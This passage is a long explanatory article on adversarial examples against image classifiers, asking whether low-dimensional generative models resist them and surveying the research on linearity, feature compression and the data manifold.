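# Can low-dimensional generative models resist the adversarial examples that fool feed-forward classifiers?

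## What is the argument, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, though a person sees no relevant difference. In the best-studied case, images, an attacker changes the pixel values of a frog picture by amounts too small to notice, and a model that labelled the original "frog" labels the altered copy "truck". Researchers have known of the problem since 2013 and have built hundreds of models meant to resist it. Some proposed defences rely on generative models, which produce images instead of labelling them. Many generative models build every image from a short list of numbers, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, and researchers hope that adversarial images are not among them.

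### Classifiers and the changes that fool them

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each picture is a list of D = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so one brightness step in an ordinary image file equals 1/255.

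A classifier is a function f that maps those D numbers to K scores, one for each class (K = 10 here). The predicted class is the one with the highest score. Most image classifiers are feed-forward, meaning the network computes the scores in a single pass, with no step that checks the prediction against the image.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, give the usual formal definition. Take an image x whose correct class is y. A successful adversarial perturbation is a list δ of D small numbers, one to add to each pixel value, for which

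argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In words, the classifier gives its highest score for the altered image to a wrong class, and the alteration is no larger than ε, the perturbation budget. Two common measures of the alteration's size are the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

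On CIFAR-10, the usual budgets for an attacker are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. The L-infinity budget allows each of an image's 3,072 values to change by up to eight brightness steps, about 3% of the scale. The L2 budget limits the combined change across all values, so an attacker could change every value by a little over two steps or a single value by half the scale. Changing every value by the full L-infinity allowance gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

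Researchers choose these budgets so that the correct label should stay the same anywhere inside them, which is nearly true. *RobustBench* assumes this by convention, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested it on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that the paper's best classifier got wrong under attack. Every participant in the small study did worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, by at least 21%. If people would get the remaining 7,371 attacked images right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Some changes within the budget therefore alter what a person sees, so a perfect score is probably the wrong target.

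Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly no matter how the attacker changes them within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, so testers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that are still labeled correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack could cause more errors.

Most attacks follow the gradient, which measures how fast the classifier's error would rise as each pixel value increases. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the error, trims the total change to fit the perturbation budget, and repeats. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

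A standard set of attacks can fail to find adversarial examples that exist. For instance, a defence may look strong only because it breaks the gradient that guides the attack. The serious test of a new defence is therefore an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. Adaptive attacks matter a lot for generative models because several of the generator-based systems run an optimisation loop while they classify, and no standard attack measures such systems reliably. *RobustBench* excludes all classifiers of this kind for that reason, so their robust accuracy has to be measured with attacks tailored to them.

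The main rival to these systems is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 adversarially trained models in the *RobustBench* ranking with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at a perturbation size of 8/255 correctly labels 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary classifier correctly labels 99.5% of clean images. The 98 models in that category average 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% on attacked ones.

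### Generators, their range and the data manifold

A generator, or decoder, works in the opposite direction from a classifier. It is a learned function G that turns a list z of k numbers, called the latent code, into an image of D pixel values, where k is much smaller than D. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) used codes of 64 numbers for handwritten digits of 784 pixels, and 128 numbers for CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and frogs.

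The range of a generator G is the set of all images G(z) that it can produce from all possible codes z. Most images are outside this range. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) defines the projection of an image x onto the range as the image G(z\*) closest to x, where z\* is the code that minimises ‖x − G(z)‖. Finding that code is called inverting the generator. The usual method is gradient descent, which starts from some code and adjusts its k numbers to bring G(z) closer to x until the distance stops falling. This search is not guaranteed to find the closest image.

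The manifold assumption is the hypothesis that natural images lie near a curved, low-dimensional set inside pixel space, called the data manifold. If it holds, 128 numbers could be enough to describe an image with 3,072 pixel values. The reasoning is that almost every random list of 3,072 numbers looks like television static, while photographs are rare and vary in fairly few ways. A frog turns, the light changes, or the camera moves closer, and each of these changes shifts thousands of pixel values together.

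In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) contrast clean data with noise, which spreads over all the dimensions of pixel space. They embedded two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained a network with layers only 256 units wide. The network could learn to output the clean data, but it failed badly when trained to output the noise, which has too many independent parts to fit through such a narrow network.

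The manifold is an idealisation. The proofs in *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) assume that images lie exactly on one, but the paper acknowledges that real images only concentrate near it, so the set of real images has some thickness. Li and colleagues assume a separate manifold for each class, such as one for frogs and one for aeroplanes, and most versions of the argument need a similar assumption.

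The range and the manifold are easy to confuse. The manifold is where natural images lie, and nobody has direct access to it. The range is the set of images a particular trained network can output. Training is meant to make the range match the manifold, and how well it does so is an empirical question.

An altered image is on-manifold if it still lies on the data manifold and off-manifold if it does not. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) looks for on-manifold adversarial examples by changing an image's code instead of its pixels. It adds a small change ζ to the code z and decodes z + ζ into a new image.

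Three families of generative model come up repeatedly.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent code in one pass, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that in a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and training gives the space of codes a simple probabilistic structure. New codes drawn from that space decode into plausible images, so the decoder can serve as a generator by itself.

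**Generative adversarial networks (GANs).** *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced a generator that turns random codes into images and trains against a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the real data. "Adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples. A GAN has no encoder. Training never infers a code from an image (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026), so anyone who wants an image's code has to invert the generator or train an encoder separately.

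To train a **diffusion model**, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, add random noise to images in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the original images remains, and train a network to undo the steps. The model makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time.

Diffusion models fit the argument less well than the other two. In the model of Ho and colleagues, the noise has the same number of dimensions as the image, so a CIFAR-10 picture of 3,072 values starts from 3,072 random numbers. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) also contrasts diffusion models with variational autoencoders on this point. A pixel-space diffusion model may still produce natural-looking images nearly every time, but because of what its denoising network has learned rather than because a short code rules out other images.

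Many current systems avoid this by using latent diffusion, which Li and He describe as the default choice in the field. Such a system first trains an autoencoder and then runs the diffusion process on its codes, so a decoder produces the final image from a compressed input. "Low-dimensional generator" therefore covers GANs, the decoders of variational autoencoders and, more loosely, latent diffusion, but not diffusion on raw pixels.

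### The argument in five steps

In *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022) suspect that feed-forward classifiers are brittle because they map many dimensions to few, which lets an attacker find small input changes that have large effects on the output. A generator instead maps few dimensions to many, and its outputs stay on the manifold it has learned. Inverting it therefore "cannot generate images that are arbitrarily close to adversarial examples", and they call the resulting classifier robust by construction.

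*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) gives the geometric half of the argument. Suppose each class has its own manifold and a classifier separates these manifolds correctly. Then any image it misclassifies must lie off all of them, and moving that image to the nearest manifold should restore the right label.

Put together, the reasoning runs:

1. Feed-forward classifiers react strongly to some tiny changes in the input.
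2. Those changes take the image off the data manifold.
3. A generator's range stays close to the data manifold.
4. So the generator cannot produce the fooling images.
5. So a system that recognises images through the generator, or searches for images through it, is protected.

The premises are different kinds of claim. Premise 1 is an observation that anyone can repeat. Its cause is disputed, and the mismatch of dimensions is only one candidate.

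Premise 2, which Li and colleagues call the "off-manifold" conjecture, has to hold for every change within the budget that fools the classifier. Showing that the usual attacks leave the manifold would not be enough, because an attacker who knows about the defence can look for exceptions.

Premise 3 is a claim about particular trained networks, so it could be false for one generator and true for a better one. The range can also err in the other direction by leaving out natural images. This doesn't violate premise 3, but if a generator can't produce a certain kind of frog, a system that depends on it may mislabel that frog even without an attacker.

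Step 4 depends on distances, although it looks like plain deduction. A fooling image is by definition within ε of a natural one, so "close to the manifold" has to mean closer than the fooling images are.

### Recognising through a generator and searching through one

Step 5 covers two different uses. The first is recognition, where the system has to label an image it is given, and the second is search, where it has to produce an image that scores well by some measure.

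Alirezaei and Tasdizen built a recogniser around a generator that draws an image from a class, such as trouser or sandal, and a code. For each class, the system searches for the code whose image is closest to the query image, taking 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes. It then chooses the class with the best match, after a correction that favours codes likely under the distribution of codes used in training. A system like this, which chooses the class whose model best explains the input, is called a generative classifier. The version in Li and colleagues compares probabilities instead of distances, using Bayes' rule to combine the probability of the image given each class with the probability of the class.

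Purification keeps the ordinary classifier and puts a generative model in front of it to remove the perturbation. Jalal and colleagues describe a basic form, called Invert and Classify, in order to attack it. The system projects the incoming image onto the generator's range. If the projection is too far from the original, the system rejects the image as unnatural. Otherwise, the classifier labels the projection.

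In both designs, the attacker can submit any 3,072 numbers within the budget, whether or not the generator could produce that image. Step 4 limits the images that the system can compare with the input or substitute for it. Whether that limit protects against the attack depends on which code the system chooses. Evidence that recognition is robust must therefore come from accuracy under adaptive attacks on the whole system, including the part that finds the code.

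A search can produce adversarial examples even without an attacker. Suppose someone has a scoring model s and wants the picture that it scores as most frog-like. They can adjust all 3,072 pixel values to raise s(x), but this is the same kind of computation as an attack and can produce an image that scores very high without looking like anything recognizable. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI safety, makes the general point that a function that is right on virtually all natural inputs is still unsafe for guiding an enormous search over unnatural ones. The alternative is to adjust only the k numbers of the code z to raise s(G(z)). Every candidate is then in the generator's range, so step 4 applies directly.

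Robust accuracy would be a poor test of this second use, because the search does not start from a natural image with a known label, and no perturbation budget keeps it near one. A more useful experiment would run the search until the scores are far outside their ordinary range, then have people or an independent model judge whether the resulting images deserve those scores. A GAN could do well on that test because everything it generates looks natural, and still be a bad basis for recognition if a small change to an input image of a frog made the inversion settle on the code for a truck.

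## Why can a tiny change in the input cause a large change in a classifier's output?

The case for generative models depends partly on why adversarial examples fool feed-forward classifiers. Alirezaei and Tasdizen suspect that the cause is the reduction from many dimensions to few, but in most explanations the reduction itself is not the cause.

### Small changes that add up

The oldest of these explanations is mostly arithmetic. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

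w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D.

An attacker adds a perturbation δ in which no entry exceeds ε. The score then changes by w·δ, a sum of D terms that the attacker can choose one by one. To push the score up as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total change is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_D|) = ε‖w‖₁.

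A CIFAR-10 image has D = 3,072 pixel values. If every weight has the same size m, some positive and some negative, changing each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255 can move the score by up to 8/255 × 3,072 × m, or about 96m. If each value instead goes up or down by ε on a coin flip, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is ε × m × √D, or about 1.7m. The two perturbations have the same size in both L-infinity and L2, but the worst-case one moves the score about 55 times as far. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still fail under attack.

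Whether 96m is a large change depends on how much the score varies between ordinary images. If the signs of the weights follow no pattern and pixel values typically differ from their average by 0.25, scores typically differ from their average by 0.25 × m × √D, or about 14m. The attack moves the score about seven times that far by changing each pixel by 3% of the brightness scale.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This ε is far larger than the CIFAR-10 one, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily even after the attack.

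Near a given image, a deep network's error J behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights: J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x)·δ. The same reasoning gives the perturbation δ = ε × sign(∇J(x)), which takes a single gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, it fooled a network of piecewise linear "maxout" units on 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

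"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks are nearly linear by design, because nearly linear units are easy to train. The paper also tests a network of radial basis function units, which respond strongly only near one particular point. The same attack made this network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those errors was just 1.2%. Attempts to build a good deep network this way failed, because every model with enough of this behaviour to resist attack fitted even its training data badly.

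The formula also suggests that larger images are easier to attack, since ‖w‖₁ has more terms. If m stayed fixed, the worst shift would grow in proportion to D. But training usually starts from weights of size about 1/√D, which keeps the scores in a stable range. With these weights, the shift grows as √D. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves the same √D growth for the gradients of many standard architectures before training. It also finds that average gradient size closely tracks vulnerability.

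Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, study fully connected networks with random weights. They prove that as D grows, the probability that one step along the gradient flips the sign of the output approaches 1, even though the length of the step relative to the image shrinks towards zero. The result holds for networks of any width. Because these networks are untrained, their sensitivity can't come from flaws in the training data.

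### How linear are deep networks?

For an exactly linear model, the sign step is the worst change within the L-infinity budget. Recomputing the gradient halfway would give the same signs and so the same image. If many small steps fool a network on images where one large step within the same budget fails, the gradient must have changed sign at some pixels along the way. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with an iterative version of the method, and serious tests of robustness now use iterated attacks because they find errors that the single step misses.

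Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the departure from linearity directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. They computed every point at which the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version crosses into a new region. They found many crossings, whereas there would be none under the strict linear account. On one of their two datasets, the crossings were typically 1.36 times as dense as along a line in a random direction. The gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attack had up to five times fewer crossings, although under the linear account too much linearity causes fragility.

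I would not read this as a refutation of the whole idea.

The attack works as long as the error keeps rising along one line, and two gradients with 3,072 entries can differ greatly and still give similar slopes along that line. Montanari and Wu's proof likewise requires near-linearity only in the direction of the gradient. A robust network can also be very linear, as long as its slopes are small. The linear account explains how tiny changes accumulate and why one step is often enough, but not why training produces such steep slopes.

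### Feature compression

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, attribute this sensitivity to the small number of directions that a classifier uses. They assume that it first compresses the N input values to M numbers, with M much smaller than N, and decides from those alone. An attacker can then make it answer "truck" by changing a frog picture so that its M numbers match those of a truck, without turning it into a truck picture.

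If the compression is linear, the smallest such change is the part of the difference between the frog and the truck that lies in the M directions the classifier responds to. When those directions are random, that part has about √(M/N) of the full length, or 5.7% for 3,072 values compressed to ten. Random noise spreads over all N directions, so little of it falls in those M, and the classifier tolerates much larger random changes. Xie and colleagues concede that linear compression may not be a reasonable model of practical systems.

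Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, compare networks with the best possible classifier. Their main result for linear networks concerns d training points in d dimensions, each made of random normal numbers and each with its own class. The network outputs 1 for a point's own class and 0 for every other class. Any two points are at least about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest training point tolerates any change up to half that distance, which is about 39 for d = 3,072. A change whose size does not grow with d can make the linear network give a wrong answer. In the proof's construction, this change has a root-mean-square length of 2.

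The weights for a class must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 points to output 0 for all of them, which leaves a single direction. The class's own point has a length of about 55, but its component in that direction is a standard normal number, typically around 1. The score depends only on this component, so an attacker can cancel it with a small change to the input.

This result depends heavily on the number of training points. With half as many (1,536), the part of each point perpendicular to the others is about 39 long. The network would then tolerate changes of about 28, provided its weights contained nothing beyond what the fit requires. Another theorem by Gao and colleagues covers 2^d points, but there too d − 1 irrelevant factors vary freely and leave one direction for the label. The theorems therefore describe data that fill almost every dimension, whereas under the manifold assumption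 natural images fill only a few.

For nonlinear networks, Gao and colleagues compare a straight path to the nearest image of the other class with a path that follows the gradient and changes the gap between the two class scores by the same amount. If θ is the angle between the straight path and the gradient, the gap changes only cos θ times as fast along the straight path as along the gradient. The attacker follows the gradient, so the attacker's path is roughly cos θ times as long as the straight one, if the gradients have similar sizes throughout.

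They tested this on four pairs of dog photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, with an English springer and an Afghan hound in each pair. The attack had to change the image by 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs, and the predictions were 3% to 8%. Four pairs are weak evidence, and we would also expect a good classifier to have a small cos θ here, because most of the pixel difference between two dog photographs comes from pose and background.

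### Is the drop in dimensions the cause?

In *Trust but Verify*, a longer version of the 2019 work, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2019) call fragility an "immediate and necessary consequence" of compression. Their diagnosis resembles Alirezaei and Tasdizen's. They propose to catch attacks by using a generative model to check the classifier's label against the input.

A function can compress its input heavily without being sensitive to small changes. For example, the mean of all the pixel values, f(x) = (x₁ + … + x_D)/D, reduces 3,072 numbers to one. If no pixel value changes by more than ε = 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean cannot change by more than 0.031 either. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" when the mean exceeds 0.5. An attacker can fool it only on images whose mean is already within 0.031 of the threshold, and people would also find those images hard to classify.

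If each weight in the mean gets a random sign, the result is still one number, and the worst change still moves it by exactly ε. But ordinary images now differ very little in this score. The earlier estimate of 14m, with m = 1/3,072, gives a typical spread of 0.0045, so the attack moves the score by seven times its natural spread. This function is therefore fragile and the original mean is not, although both discard the same number of dimensions.

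The difference arises because natural images vary a lot in overall brightness but hardly at all along a random pattern of signs. A classifier that relies on the random pattern has to magnify this small variation to get a usable score, which also magnifies the attacker's change. Xie and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this, because it assumes a random compression, and random directions are nearly perpendicular to the differences between classes, whereas dark and bright images differ along exactly the direction that the mean measures.

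Adversarial training can make a classifier more robust without changing its number of inputs or outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a maxout network's error rate under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, and the network still turned 784 pixel values into ten scores. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers also have the same number of inputs and outputs as ordinary ones.

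For a tiny change in the input to have a large effect, the classifier must therefore not only compress its input but also amplify directions in which natural images barely vary. Training can leave such directions unconstrained. In a linear model that learns by gradient descent, every update is a combination of training images, so the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all of those images keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the training error, but an attacker can exploit all of it. At the usual starting size of 1/√D per weight, the worst change within the CIFAR-10 budget can shift the score by about 1.7, which is large if the target scores are 0 and 1. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes a related link between robustness and the dimension of the region that a network assigns to each class.

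### Features that predict well and break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead that the training data do constrain the fragile directions, and reward the classifier for using them. In their account, images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training doesn't discourage a classifier from using them, because it rewards only correct labels.

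In their best-known experiment, they changed each training image slightly until a classifier assigned it to another class, then relabeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) recounts that a new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered images well. The small changes must therefore contain patterns that are actually associated with cats. In a companion experiment, ordinary training on a dataset reduced to robust features produced a robust network.

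The account also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both can learn the same fragile patterns from similar data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both got an attacked digit wrong, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. They attributed this to the two models learning similar weights. Montanari and Wu note that the explanations are compatible, since fragile features can explain why training puts large weights where it does, and the linear arithmetic describes what an attacker can do with those weights.

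But fragile features can't be the whole cause, because the random networks in Montanari and Wu's proof have learned no features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Gao and colleagues, citing *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, add that networks trained on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. They also argue that a fragile feature may be a fragment of a robust one. If so, removing it from the data would discard something a robust classifier needs.

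Two further papers propose that the weakness can come from how networks store features. A layer with n units can represent many more than n features if only a few are active at a time, but their directions then overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this by activating many features slightly, so that their small overlaps with a target feature add up. Ordinary images rarely cause this, because they activate few features at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) demonstrates the effect in toy models and vision transformers, and concludes that the overlap is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary.

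### The same images with more pixels

Small and large images usually come from different datasets, so comparisons between them mix the effects of size and content. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, avoided this by shrinking the same images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB).

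At each size they trained four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. Each had an undefended version and three defended ones, which used JPEG compression of the input, denoising, or adversarial training, for 192 networks in all. They then measured how much an iterated attack had to change the images to fool each network on 90% of those it had classified correctly. They measured this change as the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value.

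The table compares the smallest and largest images. Each L2 length is the square root of the product of the MSE and the number of pixel values.

| Dataset and network | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | Reduction | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust network at each size | 6.67e-4 | 4.32e-5 | 15-fold | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| VegSeed, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 2.42e-4 | 4.32e-5 | 5.6-fold | 1.7 to 4.6 |
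| Food-30, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 3.16e-4 | 5.68e-5 | 5.6-fold | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust network at each size | 7.11e-5 | 3.08e-6 | 23-fold | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The 15-fold reduction on VegSeed overstates the effect of size, because it compares an EfficientNet at 64 pixels with a ResNet-50 at 400. With ResNet-50 at both sizes, the reduction is 5.6-fold, the same as on Food-30. The typical change to each value shrank, but the total length of the perturbation grew, because a 400-pixel image has 39 times as many values. "Easier to attack" here means the change is fainter at each pixel, which is probably closer to what a viewer would notice than total length is.

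One popular explanation for such a trend is the concentration of measure. In a cube with very many dimensions, almost all of the volume lies close to any region that fills at least half of it. Several theorems use this fact to prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable, but they assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly over pixel space. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, for example, puts the chance that an image is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε at no less than

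1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest probability density of the class.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by measuring the volume of a box just large enough to hold all the images of a class. The volume shrinks as e^(−λn), where n is the number of pixel values. For the average VegSeed class, λ rose from 0.80 for images 32 pixels wide to 2.91 for images 96 pixels wide. A class packed into such a small volume must have a very high density somewhere, so U is at least e^(λn), which is more than e^2,400 even for the smaller images. The guaranteed probability then falls below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these images. The volumes are rough, since the team had to pad out each class with flipped, rotated and cropped copies, but the probability falls below zero by a very wide margin.

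A robust classifier should be more feasible when each class is tightly packed, provided the classes are also far enough apart, which is hard to check for real images. In practice, the networks became more fragile as the images grew. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, or the design of neural networks. A larger network input cannot be the only cause, because the CLIP encoder receives every image at 224 by 224 pixels, whatever its original size, and the MSE needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier on VegSeed still fell tenfold as the images grew.

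A classifier doesn't have to become more fragile per pixel as images get larger. Suppose it averaged each block of a 400-pixel image to make a 64-pixel one, then applied the robust 64-pixel network. To shift a block's average at the lowest MSE, an attacker would have to change every pixel in the block by the same amount, so the attack would need the same MSE as on the small image. However, averaging loses fine detail, and the networks in the study were generally more accurate on larger clean images. It is still unknown whether a classifier can use that detail without the added fragility.

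## Do the fooling images lie away from natural images?

The case for generators depends on the off-manifold conjecture, the idea that the small changes that fool a classifier move the image off the data manifold. The usual argument for it is that training constrains a classifier's scores only on the training images. If those images all lie near the manifold, the scores away from it can be almost anything.

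### What training leaves alone

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Their network turns D pixel values into a single score, whose sign gives the class:

N(x) = u₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m max(0, w_m·x).

The weights in each wᵢ start as random numbers of size about 1/√D, and training changes only these weights. All the training images lie in a flat subspace that leaves out ℓ of the D directions. As in a linear model, the weights keep their random starting values in the missing directions.

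The score therefore stays steep in the missing directions. With high probability, its slope there is at least √(kℓ/(2mD)), where k is the number of hidden units that are active for the image. If half the units are active and almost all directions are missing, this bound is about 0.5, so a change of length 2 could move the score by about 1. For comparison, an image of 3,072 values with a typical size of 1 has a length of about 55.

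A steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the label will flip, so a second theorem constructs a change that flips it. The direction of this change is the same for every image that the network puts in the same class. But the theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²D), which allows only about eight hidden units for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

Melamed and colleagues also show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust in the directions in which the data do not vary. This fits their explanation, since both shrink the weights that otherwise remain in those directions after training. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* reports that aligning a model's gradients with the main directions in which the data vary made it more robust to gradient-based attacks.

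Real images only roughly fit the assumption of a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%. Images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so training constrains the weights there, but only weakly.

### Room off the manifold

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasize codimension, the number of dimensions of pixel space minus that of the manifold. Pixel space for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 dimensions, so a 20-dimensional manifold of CIFAR-10 images would have a codimension of 3,052. If an attacker can start from any point on the manifold and move up to ε, a robust classifier must be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. That region is a tube around the manifold with all 3,072 dimensions, even though the manifold has only 20.

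Training images cover the manifold far better than they cover the tube. Suppose the manifold is a flat two-dimensional sheet, with training points on a grid dense enough that every point of the sheet is within ε of one. The paper's bound then implies that at most π/D of the tube lies within ε of a training point, where D is the dimension of the surrounding space. That is about 3% in 100 dimensions and 0.1% in 3,072. Nearly all of a high-dimensional tube's volume is close to its outer surface, and a ball of radius ε around a training point reaches that surface only in directions perpendicular to the sheet. A classifier could therefore be right throughout these balls and still be wrong in most of the tube.

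To test the effect of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to separate two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, using 1,000 points from each. The best boundary would tolerate any change shorter than 1. They then added dimensions in which every data point was zero. The networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew, although the task had not changed.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, labelled the same attacked points almost perfectly at every codimension. Extra directions therefore give an attacker more ways to change an input, but they are harmful only if the classifier's scores change along them.

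The experiment also measured how many of the adversarial perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. With a codimension of 1, 88% did, compared with 11% of random directions. With a codimension of 500, 93% did, which is lower than chance, because more than 99.9% of random directions in 501 dimensions are that close to perpendicular. When the codimension is as high as it is for images, almost every small change, harmless or not, leaves the manifold.

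*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists this work among several papers that found that adversarial examples are off-manifold, and notes that their experiments used synthetic data and small datasets.

### A likelihood test on CIFAR-10

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) looked for the same effect in photographs. They used a PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image row by row and predicts the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. A PixelCNN gives every possible image some probability, so the test measures how improbable an image is, not how far it lies from a manifold.

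They trained the PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images only. Then they attacked a separate classifier, a ResNet with 92% accuracy, using four methods with a budget of 8/255. For each new image they counted the training images that the PixelCNN rated no more probable than the new one. If T of the N training images meet this condition, the p-value is

p = (T + 1)/(N + 1).

If a new image comes from the same distribution as the training images, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The clean test images came close to this pattern, but the attacked images departed from it, with systematically lower probabilities. The difference was clearest for the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, and smaller for two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

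Images with added random noise fail the same test. Song and colleagues measure how improbable an image is in bits per pixel value, and clean test images average 3.0. Only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images exceeded 4.5 bits, but 9,874 did after they added random noise of up to eight brightness steps. The ResNet still labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly. An image can therefore be very improbable under a generative model without fooling a classifier, which agrees with the geometry of the circles.

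The case for generators survives this, because it requires fooling images to be off the manifold but doesn't require harmless ones to be on it. But it does mean that being off the manifold can't be what makes an image fool the classifier. A more serious limit is that none of the four attacks was designed to keep the image probable. When Song and colleagues built a defence on the finding, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced its accuracy to 9% with an attack tailored to it.

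### How much of pixel space does a network call "cat"?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If the manifold for "cat" spreads through most of pixel space, every picture of a dog or an aeroplane is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

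To sample this set, they started from an image with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They changed it step by step in the direction that raised the network's confidence in the class, kept all values between 0 and 1, and stopped once the confidence passed 90%. On CIFAR-10 they collected up to a million samples per class, then estimated the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio depends on how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it equals

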